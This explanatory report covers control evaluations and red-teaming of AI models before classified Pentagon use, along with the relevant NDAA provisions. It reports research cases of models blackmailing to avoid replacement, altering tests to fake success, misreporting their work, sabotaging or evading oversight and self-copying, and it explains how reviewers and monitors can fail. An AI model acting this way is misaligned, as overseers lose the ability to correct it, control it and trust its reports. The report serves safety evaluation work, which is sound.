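# Control evaluations and red-teaming of AI systems before classified military deployment

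## What is a control evaluation, and why run one before classified use?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent serious harm if the system were working against its operators. The testers assume that the system is hostile, even if they have no evidence that it is, then assign someone to act on its behalf and see what the safeguards catch. The method comes from AI safety research. It now has practical importance for governments because the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) runs commercial AI models on networks that hold military and intelligence secrets.

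The worry behind the test is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of objectives other than those its developers or operators intended. Developers train a modern model on examples and rewards rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so it can learn something that merely resembles the intended goal. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an example. Researchers trained a program to reach a coin in a series of obstacle courses, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the right-hand edge anyway. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and its training had never distinguished between the two.

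The coin-seeking program did not conceal anything. Scheming is more serious because a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its true objectives or capabilities. CNAS points out that large language models, unlike the coin-seeker, learn from a huge body of human writing about goals, strategy and deception, which gives them at least the general capacity to scheme.

In a control evaluation, the red team plays the AI model as the adversary. In military and security work, a red team usually imitates a foreign enemy or a hacker. The blue team designs and runs the safeguards being tested: the permissions, monitoring, human review and shutdown arrangements around a deployed model.

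### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agency wants a model to sort intelligence reports and draft summaries on a classified network. A capability evaluation would measure what the model can do, such as whether it could find and exploit a flaw in the network's software. If it could not, its goals would matter much less. But the next version might be able to, and a model capable enough to be worth deploying can often do some damage.

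In a scheming evaluation, testers place the model in situations that give it some reason to deceive, then look for lying, sabotage or concealment. The results are hard to interpret because the model may recognise that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. On some misalignment evaluations, according to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic dampened the parts of the newer model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. A clean result can therefore mean either that the model is sound or that it noticed the test.

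A control evaluation is less exposed to this problem because it measures the safeguards. The agency assumes the model would try to do harm, and a red team tries to do that harm with the access the model would have. The result is narrow. It shows only whether this red team could bring about a particular harm with that access and those safeguards. If the agency later lets the same model send email, the result no longer applies. A control evaluation also depends on capability evaluation, since a red team less able than the model would make the safeguards look better than they are.

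### Secrecy levels and defence testing

The US government sorts classified information into Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do. A person needs two things to see any of it: a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a work-related need for the particular material. Even a skilled tester cannot examine a model running on a classified network without a clearance.

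Cloud systems have their own security grades, called Impact Levels, under the Defense Information Systems Agency, as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* explains. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data up to Secret. "Level 7" appears in announcements for the most highly classified systems, though Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it only a "semi-official term".

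The Pentagon tests what it buys first under controlled conditions (developmental testing) and then under realistic ones (operational testing). A control evaluation could begin in the developmental stage. But some safeguards depend on a tired analyst reading an alert at the end of a shift, and testers would learn little about those without a realistic trial.

### Which models are on classified networks now

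In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies are to deploy their AI on both Level 6 and Level 7 for "lawful operational use" (War Department press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). OpenAI, Google and Reflection build models, as does SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies.

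It also takes time to get from an agreement to a running model. Breaking Defense reported that several companies were still settling contract details on the day of the announcement, and the department gave no dates or prices.

There seems to be no public list of the models in service. The best evidence is a remark Michael made to reporters in September, reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said people working on Maven liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates, is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and Anthropic's Claude had earlier run there on classified networks. So OpenAI's and xAI's models are very probably in classified use. The public evidence for Google's Gemini is thinner and amounts to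 little more than the agreement itself.

GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal for Pentagon staff, is separate and unclassified. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT were added on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT first went through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. An official of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's AI office, said in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) that the department wants to extend GenAI.mil to the classified Levels 6 and 7.

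Anthropic is missing from the May list although it was the first frontier AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and early in 2026 the department designated it a supply chain risk. Michael said in September that the move away from Anthropic was about 90 percent complete and that Maven had switched months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude around the end of that month, and several said Maven was still using it (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline).

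In early October the department declared that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", a statement also reported in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. When CNBC asked Michael on November 20 whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". His wording leaves room for some remaining use, though the exchange comes from a weak source, Freedom Bunker's repost *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The litigation continues: a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and on November 18 the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

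Further change is likely. On October 27, Michael ordered an advisory board to study how commercial AI and cloud services get onto classified networks, including the security approvals they need, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

For anyone planning a control evaluation, the turnover of models matters more than the quarrel. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that these models "are not just plug and play" once an organisation has built them into its systems. Results from testing the safeguards around Claude in Maven would have little bearing on Grok in Maven until somebody had checked the new model's abilities and its new connections. Michael himself says the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week, so a test that takes half a year to arrange could easily cover a model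 that has already been replaced.

### Why assume that the model is hostile

CNAS, writing in March 2026, gives several reasons why misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. War produces situations unlike anything in a model's training, and adversaries try hard to create more of them. A wrong goal that went unnoticed in ordinary use could show up in those situations, as the coin-seeker's did when somebody moved the coin. Models also learn from text that includes many stories of military AI turning on its makers, and some evidence suggests that such stories influence behaviour.

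What the military wants from models also fits awkwardly with how developers train them. Developers commonly aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, but intelligence and military work calls for withholding information from people without the right clearance, deceiving an enemy and using force. A model would have to do these things when authorised without learning to do them when unauthorised.

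Nobody has measured the effect these reasons predict, and CNAS concedes that researchers have done only limited work on whether military settings make models more prone to misbehave. The point about fiction looks weakest, partly because developers can filter what goes into training. The point about unfamiliar situations is much stronger because it assumes only a kind of failure that researchers have already produced in simple programs, not a hidden motive.

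CNAS's argument about access is even stronger. Organisations now generally limit what a model can see and do. For example, a planning system has no authority to carry out its plans, and a cyber model runs in a sealed environment under human oversight. As models improve, organisations face pressure to lift these limits, because a planning system is more useful when connected to command systems, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy already treats delay as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. Each extension of access increases the harm that could result if the organisation has misjudged the model.

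CNAS argues that agencies using frontier AI in sensitive work should run red-team exercises that assume the model is misaligned, to learn whether the safeguards would detect and contain it. The red team should have the same access the model would have, such as the ability to read and send email or open code repositories, and should look for ways to cause harm. The reason to do this before deployment is that some harms can't be reversed, such as the disclosure of a secret. If a model copied itself to an outside system, its operators would lose most of their means of changing it or shutting it down, although such copying is much harder from a network with no outside connection.

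Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* reaches a similar conclusion from personnel security. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, so it has a stake in more such testing, but the argument is easy to check. The US government uses the term "insider risk" for the risk that a person with authorised access will damage national security, whether or not they mean to. AI models now have such access, and in research settings they have shown early forms of damaging conduct, including leaking, sabotage and attempts to escape oversight.

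To guard against human insiders, the government investigates people before clearing them, keeps vetting them afterwards, and monitors what they do on classified networks. Apollo Research finds that most of the rules are written for "a person" or "personnel", so a model with the same access may fall outside them. Newer proposals keep much of this focus on people. Two senators introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in September 2026. As The Vanguard USA (2026) describes it, the bill treats models mostly as something to protect, and would make large AI suppliers report on staff vetting and on the theft of or tampering with their models.

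Apollo wants three measures: adversarial tests in the setting where the model will be used, continuous monitoring, and safeguards that would prevent harm even if the model got past both. A control evaluation is the natural way to check the safeguards, and an Apollo memo from October 2025 covers the adversarial testing.

Apollo, however, overstates the similarity when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Models are easier to control in some ways, because an administrator can withdraw a model's access immediately and log all its output, while a clerk can carry papers out in a bag. But a flaw in a model can do wider damage than one disloyal analyst because every copy shares it, which is why CNAS warns against relying on a single model family. Personnel security still offers a more modest lesson, which is that governments keep monitoring people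 after vetting them.

### Is the danger real enough to test for?

Much of the evidence for misalignment comes from staged experiments. In the one CNAS describes at most length, from June 2025, Anthropic's researchers put leading models into a simulated company, where the models regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Critics called the scenarios contrived, and the researchers acknowledged that so many cues to misbehave would seldom occur together in real life. CNAS finds the criticism reasonable and adds that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployment. Apollo gives a similar caveat about its own examples. CNAS argues, however, that failure in a contrived scenario is still failure, and so limits what developers can promise about other scenarios. That is fair, but an agency can't use it to estimate how often models will misbehave.

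Misbehaviour in conditions closer to ordinary use is milder. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not done, in contradiction of its own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered a software test so that a failed task looked like a success. An invented source in an intelligence summary could do real harm, but a careful reviewer has a decent chance of finding it, and it is very different from a model conspiring against the people who run it. Developers have sometimes reduced such behaviour while making their models more capable.

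In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, so the effects of an experiment are no longer always confined to it. Because these incidents happened during tests, they provide little evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday work.

The most specific public allegation about the Pentagon's own networks is disputed. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes a WIRED investigation into an Accenture contractor who reportedly connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system used by several intelligence agencies. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months with administrative access, and it appears to have sent login credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations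 to be without merit. The network was unclassified and connected to the internet, unlike the Pentagon's classified networks, which are cut off from outside ones.

If every detail is right, permissions and monitoring failed for two months, which would make the episode good evidence about safeguards. It would still be poor evidence of misalignment, because a person gave the agent its access and nothing public suggests that the agent had aims of its own. CNAS observes that a model under an enemy's influence may look much like a misaligned one in practice, and that many of the same tools detect both. A control evaluation of that system might have exposed the weakness in either case.

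There appears to be no public report of a model on a classified US network working against its operators. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because such a report would probably be classified.

The doubts therefore mainly affect how much testing an agency should pay for, and where. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil could not access an email inbox. A model that only answers questions, with a person reading every reply, may need only a modest check. The case for testing is far stronger for an agent that writes code or conducts cyber operations on a secret network. CNAS considers the risk most acute in cyber operations and AI research, because a misaligned model there could do things its operators might never be able to undo.

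## How is a control evaluation run, and what does its result show?

In an invented example, an intelligence office wants to give its analysts an assistant on a Secret network. The assistant, built on a commercial model, would read incoming reports and draft summaries. It could also send email inside the network and change code in a repository that holds the scripts for routing reports to the right desks. The office expects it to take about 10,000 actions a day, counting each message, file read or code change as one. The office would use ordinary safeguards. The assistant has limited permissions, software flags some of its actions, cleared staff review the flagged ones, and a duty officer can switch it off.

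### Running the test

The office first writes down exactly what it plans to deploy, including the model version and every permission, and then lists the outcomes that must not happen. Each outcome must be specific enough to score. For example, "nobody stops a report before it reaches the mailbox of someone with no need to know its contents" can be scored, while "the assistant leaks secrets" is too vague. Another forbidden outcome could be that a harmful code change goes into use. The office might also include distorted summaries, but these take more work to score. Every summary leaves things out, so somebody has to mark in advance which warnings a good one must keep.

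Next the office builds a test copy of the part of the network where the assistant would work, with made-up reports, dummy mailboxes and a duplicate of the repository. Nothing that happens there can do real harm. The permissions and the reviewers' instructions, shifts and workload should match the planned deployment. A convincing copy is hard to make on a classified network, but even a crude one can show whether the off switch works.

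The red team then takes the assistant's place. It decides what the assistant does in each run and tries to bring about one of the forbidden outcomes, using exactly the access the real assistant would have. The blue team runs the safeguards without knowing which pieces of work hide an attempt. Most of the work should be legitimate, because reviewers who know that every flagged message is an attack will catch far more than they would on a normal working day. The testers should also record how much legitimate work the safeguards stopped or delayed, because a blue team that blocks everything lets no harm through but leaves the office without a usable assistant.

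Someone outside both teams should score the evaluation. In US cyber exercises, a white team does this. According to *White Team*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this group referees between mock attackers and defenders, scores them, helps set the rules and metrics beforehand, and normally reports the results. In a related NIST entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team defends over a significant period and in a representative operational setting, so a single afternoon's demonstration would not qualify.

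For the assistant, the judge counts the harm that the safeguards failed to stop. The safeguards have worked if they block an attempt before it does any harm. It is less clear how to score an attempt that somebody notices an hour later. An hour is too late for the email, because the recipient may have read the report, but it may be soon enough for the code change if the script has not yet run. The office has to decide how to score such cases before the first run, or each team will argue for the interpretation that favors it.

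Finally, the office compares the count with a limit it set beforehand. Suppose the limit for each outcome was a failure rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and the red team made 300 attempts at each. No report reached the wrong mailbox, but four harmful code changes went into use. The assistant has passed on email and failed on code. The office can fix its review of code changes and test again, cancel the deployment, or let the assistant read the repository without changing it. The last option is the quickest, but the analysts lose something they wanted.

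The office needs to set the limit early because four failures in 300 sounds small, and managers who have already promised the analysts an assistant will be tempted to accept it.

### Apollo's plan for the Pentagon

Apollo Research's October 2025 memo, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), seems to be the most detailed public plan for fitting such tests into US defence procurement. The memo is addressed to the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NIST, and CAISI, which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had asked these bodies to refine the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI and to produce an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies.

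Pentagon policy already required AI to be reliable and governable. A reliable system dependably does what its designers built it to do and avoids doing undesirable things. A governable system can be disengaged or deactivated by its operators when it misbehaves. Apollo proposes tests for both requirements.

Testers would assess a model's reliability with scheming evaluations, checking at least whether it disables its oversight, tries to copy itself elsewhere, underperforms on purpose, sabotages work, secretly passes on information, games its own scoring, gives itself access it should not have, or lies. Pistillo and Stix compare this to a background check. They know of no test that can prove a model reliable, so testers can only look for reasons to doubt it.

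Governability also calls for control evaluations, because the safeguards still have to prevent harm if a scheming evaluation misses something. Apollo wants evidence that the red team was at least as good at defeating the safeguards as a misaligned model could be, and that the safeguards will probably do no worse in real use than in the test. Capability evaluations help compare the red team with the model, for example by measuring whether the model can coordinate with other models or pursue the same hidden aim across tasks. For the invented assistant, a red team that could not program would reveal very little about the repository's safeguards.

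The memo proposes that agencies run both kinds of evaluation twice, first in developmental testing, where failures are safe and easy to study. Only a model that looked sufficiently reliable and governable there would go on to operational testing. Operational testing would start with unclassified information, few permissions and low-stakes work such as document automation, then gradually raise the sensitivity, permissions and stakes. If testers saw worrying behaviour, they would return the model to developmental testing for closer study.

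Starting with limited access is safer because a test on real secrets gives those secrets to a model that the testers do not yet trust. The office might start the assistant on unclassified summaries, then add email, then Secret reports, and finally the repository. But the early stages can't show much about the later ones, so the office would need another control evaluation each time it added a permission that made a new harm possible.

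Apollo proposes setting the expected results in the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, the document in which a Pentagon programme lays out its tests and thresholds. The plan would list the evaluations, the testers' access to the model, the time and resources, the number of tests and the acceptable failure rates. After testing, officials would compare the results with the plan to decide whether a model should leave developmental testing and whether to deploy it. The memo includes a sample requirement that sets a maximum number of instances of a particular behaviour that testers should find over thousands of hours of red-teaming and thousands of tests. The requirement also specifies the testers' experience, resources and access, but Apollo leaves the numbers blank.

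Pistillo and Stix think researchers are not yet close to a precise threshold for scheming. They want a range of acceptable rates that depends on how sensitive the use is and errs towards caution. For some uses, the acceptable rate could be 0 percent. It would also depend on the circumstances. Some scheming might be tolerable if testers gave the model a bad goal and pushed it hard to pursue that goal, but the same behaviour might not be if the model had developed the goal by itself.

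That distinction makes sense for scheming evaluations but not for control evaluations, where the red team always supplies the bad goal and any failure is a failure of the safeguards. An office could reasonably set a firm limit for its control evaluation and a loose one for its scheming evaluation.

The memo also covers the period before new guidance arrives. In mid-2025 the Pentagon engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes under "other transaction" agreements, which are contracts with largely negotiable terms. A prototype agreement can lead to a production agreement once an official finds that the project has met its success metrics. Apollo recommends including acceptable failure rates and a minimum test procedure in those metrics, and refusing the production agreement if the results are too poor. It recommends the same to the Department of Homeland Security, which can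 also sign such agreements. One reason not to wait for the guidance is that companies will probably never release these custom models to the public, so outside researchers could not examine them.

For the assistant, the metric might require that no report reaches an unauthorised mailbox in 300 independent attempts by a government-approved red team. This would give the office bargaining power, because the company wants the larger contract. But the office runs many of the safeguards itself. If a report got out because the night reviewer had 400 flags waiting, the company could fairly object to losing the contract. The metrics would have to separate product faults from problems with the office's staffing, and Apollo does not explain how to do that.

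### Putting numbers in the blanks

Probability can fill in some of Apollo's blanks. Suppose the red team makes *n* independent attempts against the same safeguards and none succeeds. If the safeguards' true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no attempt succeeding is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

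Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can claim only that its risk is probably below 3 percent.

The table applies the rule to the assistant and assumes, for illustration, that each attempt takes a red-teamer two hours.

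| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure if the true rate is 1% | Red-team hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 39% | 100 |
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 6,000 |

Three hundred clean runs therefore support the claim "below 1 percent", but a hundred are too few, since the red team would miss a 1 percent weakness more than a third of the time. An agency can't simply demand a much lower rate because of the hours involved. Six hundred hours is fifteen weeks' work for one person, while 6,000 would keep three people busy for about a year. All 300 attempts must also aim for the same outcome. If the red team divided them equally among three outcomes, the office could claim only "below 3 percent" for each.

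One failure in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6 percent, and the red team would then need roughly 473 attempts in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below 1 percent. The four harmful code changes raise it to about 3 percent. The office also cannot keep repeating the test on unchanged safeguards until a series has no failures. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, a single series of 300 attempts would have about a 5 percent chance of no failures, but the chance that at least one of five such series had none would be about 22 percent.

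Apollo allows for a requirement of 0 percent, but no finite number of runs can show that the rate is zero. A contract that sets this requirement should specify how many attempts the red team must make without success.

A result of "below 1 percent" means that if the assistant makes an attempt, that attempt has a less than 1 percent chance of succeeding. The figure doesn't measure how likely the assistant is to be hostile. It also applies to each attempt separately, so a hostile assistant that could try 100 times without consequences, with a 1 percent chance each time, would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the duty officer switched it off after the first blocked attempt, its overall chance would stay at about 1 percent. The test should therefore cover what staff do after they catch an attempt.

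Cleared reviewers are a large part of the cost. If the software flags 1 percent of the assistant's 10,000 daily actions, they have 100 items to check every day, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. If the assistant never acts harmfully, all of those flags are false alarms, about 36,500 a year, and a reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless actions may well approve a harmful one. Flagging fewer actions would reduce the work but could let more harmful actions go unreviewed. A test in which reviewers see only five flags a day would therefore overstate how well the safeguards work.

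A test record without failures may provide almost no evidence about very rare failures. A July 2026 preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), calculates how far such a record should shift the odds between two possible failure rates, one half the other. After 520 trials without a failure, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, but by a factor of only 1.3 if they are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure can't double the odds. Kaur, who works at a security firm's research lab, is mainly concerned with tests of how models respond to harmful prompts, but the algebra also applies to attempts to get past safeguards.

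So if a single leak would be a catastrophe, the office needs another kind of evidence. Usually the best option is to make the leak impossible, for instance by not giving the assistant access to email, and then to check that this access is off.

By Kaur's calculation, a single failure in 520 trials still favours the 0.5 percent rate over the 1 percent rate, because at 1 percent the testers should have seen about five. But if the red team can reproduce the failure, a specific gap exists, however many other runs are clean. The office should close that gap even if the total number of failures is within the limit.

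### Why a good result may not hold

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is hard to arrange. Suppose the red team has ten ideas and tries each one 30 times with small variations. If the safeguards stop an idea once, they will probably stop it every time, so the 300 runs may provide little more evidence than ten. Ten clean runs support only a bound of about 26 percent. Automated attempts cost much less than human ones, but they have the same weakness unless they differ in ways that affect whether the safeguards stop them.

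The bound also covers only the kinds of attack that the red team tried. Statistics can account for chance in the sample, but not for attacks that nobody thought of. Drug trials that report no side effects have the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

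A weak red team is therefore worse than it may appear, because its failure can be mistaken for evidence that the safeguards work. If it would have failed against poor safeguards too, the office learns nothing from the result. By contrast, another of Kaur's examples, with numbers chosen for illustration, has a red team that would defeat poor safeguards nine times in ten and good ones once in ten. If that team makes one attempt and fails, the odds that the safeguards are good rise ninefold. An ordinary set of fixed test prompts, looking for a harm with a rate of 0.1 percent, would need about 4,400 prompts to supply as much evidence.

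The office can check whether the red team is able to find gaps by giving it a copy of the safeguards with a gap that the office already knows about. If the team misses it, the office should not put much faith in the team's failure to find gaps in the real safeguards. Finding it would not prove that the team is as able as the model, but it would show that the team can find at least some gaps.

Changes other than wider permissions can also void a sound result. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid changes in configuration make it harder to generalise from any one test. If a new version of the assistant's model is more capable than the red team was, the evidence no longer meets Apollo's condition. The safeguards would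 also be weaker if the assistant's workload doubled and the number of reviewers did not, even with no change to the software.

Much of the earlier result could stand after an update if a capability evaluation found that the new version was still no more able than the red team, and if its access and the safeguards were unchanged. The office might then repeat a sample of the old attempts and add some that use what the new version does differently. It should decide before deployment which changes call for a partial retest and which for a full one, for the same reason that it set the failure limit early.

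### What any tester needs

The steps and calculations above imply six requirements for whoever runs the test. No agency has adopted them as a standard, and an organisation could meet some of them by bringing in people from outside.

1. Clearance. The red team, the judge and anyone who reads the detailed logs need clearance for the network and a work-related need for the material on it. Made-up reports reduce how much secret material they see, but the safeguards may themselves be classified.

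2. Access to the model. Testers need the version that the office will deploy, with the same tools, settings and permissions, for long enough to complete several hundred runs. A public version of the same model may behave differently. How far they also need to see inside the model is a separate question.

3. Red-team skill. The team has to be at least as good as the model at whatever the model could use to cause harm. For the assistant this includes programming, and the standard rises with each new model.

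4. Knowledge of the mission. Somebody on the test has to know which report would do damage in whose hands, and which routing script the analysts can't do without. Very able outsiders could otherwise spend 300 attempts on harms that the office would hardly notice.

5. Independence. The tester should not depend on the company that sells the model or on the office that wants to use it. Brundage (2026) points out that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading AI developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Independence is hard to combine with knowledge of the mission, because the people who know the work best usually belong to the office. One way round this is to let them advise the red team while somebody else keeps score.

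6. Authority to delay deployment. Without it, the office can treat a failed test as advice and launch on schedule. The tester need not hold this authority personally, but the official who does should have to wait for the result and give written reasons for going ahead after a failure.

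## Does any law or policy require one?

No public US law or Pentagon policy appears to require a control evaluation. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems and the intelligence agencies' AI chief to set standards for testing models. Officials could use these orders to introduce control evaluations, but could also comply fully without running one. The act became law on December 18, 2025, and three weeks later the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that puts speed first.

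### What the Pentagon has to assess

The Pentagon's main duty to assess AI models comes from section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA. ETO AGORA's online collection of AI laws has the full text, under the title *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The Secretary of Defense must set up a team from across the department, led by the head of the CDAO. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses, and guidelines for evaluating models it might use later. The Secretary must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system.

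The framework must include performance standards, documentation requirements, test procedures, assessment methods, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. It must also let the department reuse other agencies' assessments. The section does not use the words "scheming", "misalignment" or "control evaluation", and it does not require testing of the safeguards around a model.

A control evaluation could still fit under several of these headings. The best fit is probably the ethical principles, one of which is that AI must be governable, so that operators can shut down a system that misbehaves. An off switch is weak evidence of this if nobody has tested it against a hostile system. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. For example, it could require a red team for a model that changes code on a secret network, and much less for one that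 translates manuals. The team may add any element it considers appropriate, so the CDAO could require control evaluations without a new law.

A framework without control evaluations would be just as lawful. An office could measure a model's accuracy, file the documents and get approval through FedRAMP, the government's programme for vetting commercial cloud services. FedRAMP is the only security programme section 1533 names, and it deals with unclassified data. Congress also set no pass mark and did not specify what happens to a system that fails, so the section gives nobody authority to delay a deployment.

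In *The NDAA*, a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) find the lack of pass marks partly understandable, since a number in a statute can go out of date and is hard to change. They are more critical of Congress for not defining terms such as "governance structures" and "use case-based risk".

The section does little to make the tester independent. The CDAO, which leads the team, also wants to extend GenAI.mil to classified networks, and part of the team's legal purpose is to enable the "rapid development or procurement" of models. Most of the members Congress listed come from technology and acquisition offices. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing is not on the list, although the Secretary may add it.

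### Which systems count as "major"

To count as major, a system must meet three conditions. It must be connected to, or materially affect, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. And it must support military operations, training or planning, or the department's ordinary business. Most systems on a Secret network would probably meet the first condition, and almost anything the Pentagon does counts as an operation or as business, so whether a system is major usually depends on how many people use it.

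GenAI.mil easily meets the user threshold. The hypothetical assistant from the previous section would not meet it if its office had 60 analysts, even though it can send email and change code on a Secret network. A cyber agent directed by a dozen operators would also fall short, although CNAS considers cyber operations one of the areas where misalignment is most dangerous. Basumallik and colleagues also worry that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The number of users roughly indicates how many people a bad answer could mislead, but it is a poor guide to what one agent could do with its permissions.

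The number of users also depends on what counts as one system. If ten offices each gave 60 people an assistant built on the same model, there would be 600 users in total, but each office would fall well short of 500. The definition doesn't make clear whether to count the offices together or separately.

The definition has another gap, which matters more for testing before deployment. It excludes any system that the department uses solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not yet deployed for operational use. This is sensible for laboratory experiments, but it means that the duty to assess a system begins only after deployment. For a model that the department is still considering, section 1533 provides for guidelines but does not expressly require an assessment before deployment, when a control evaluation is most useful.

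### What the intelligence agencies have to do

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, covers the intelligence community. It requires the community's Chief AI Officer to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk", with benchmarks and methods for nine qualities, including performance, safety, accountability and trustworthiness. The officer must also set standards for secure computing environments, at suitable levels of classification, where agencies can test models before acquiring them. Another clause extends the community's AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments, a description that fits the commercial models now going onto these networks quite well.

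"Safety" and "trustworthiness" are broad enough to cover scheming and control evaluations, though Congress named neither. The section's examples of common uses are machine translation and object detection and recognition. In those tasks a model produces an answer but takes no action, so a standard built around them might barely cover agents. However, the list is open-ended, and the officer could add agents to it.

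Testing before acquisition suits capability and scheming evaluations, which examine the model, better than control evaluations, because an agency may not yet have settled the model's permissions or decided who will review its actions. The agency could test the safeguards it plans to use, but would have to test again once the real ones were in place.

Section 6603 sets no deadline. It requires standards for testing but does not explicitly require agencies to test a system before buying it. Some agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), belong to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so both sections may apply to them.

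### The steering committee and the deadlines

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (ETO AGORA, 2025) creates a committee of senior officials under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must form a policy for evaluating and reducing the risks of AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, up to and including artificial general intelligence. It must also develop a strategy for advanced or general-purpose AI, which must cover whether people can override such systems through technical or other controls.

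The committee doesn't test anything itself, but it could recommend control evaluations as evidence that an override works. Its report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The report is therefore one of the few places where the public might learn what the department plans to do.

Basumallik and colleagues are unsure how much the committee will achieve. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Pentagon in March 2026 asking for a briefing on the committee. By June 30, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public material showing whether it existed.

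| Due date | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the steering committee (section 1535) | No public sign of it by June 30, 2026 |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the assessment team (section 1533) | Unconfirmed |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on particular uses of AI (section 1533) | Not yet due |
| January 31, 2027 | Send the steering committee's report to Congress (section 1535) | Not yet due |
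| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework (section 1533) | Not yet due |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major systems (section 1533) | Not yet due |

The Pentagon may have met both 2026 deadlines without telling the public. Section 1533 requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step. A missed deadline does not by itself trigger a briefing, so members of Congress would have to notice it and ask.

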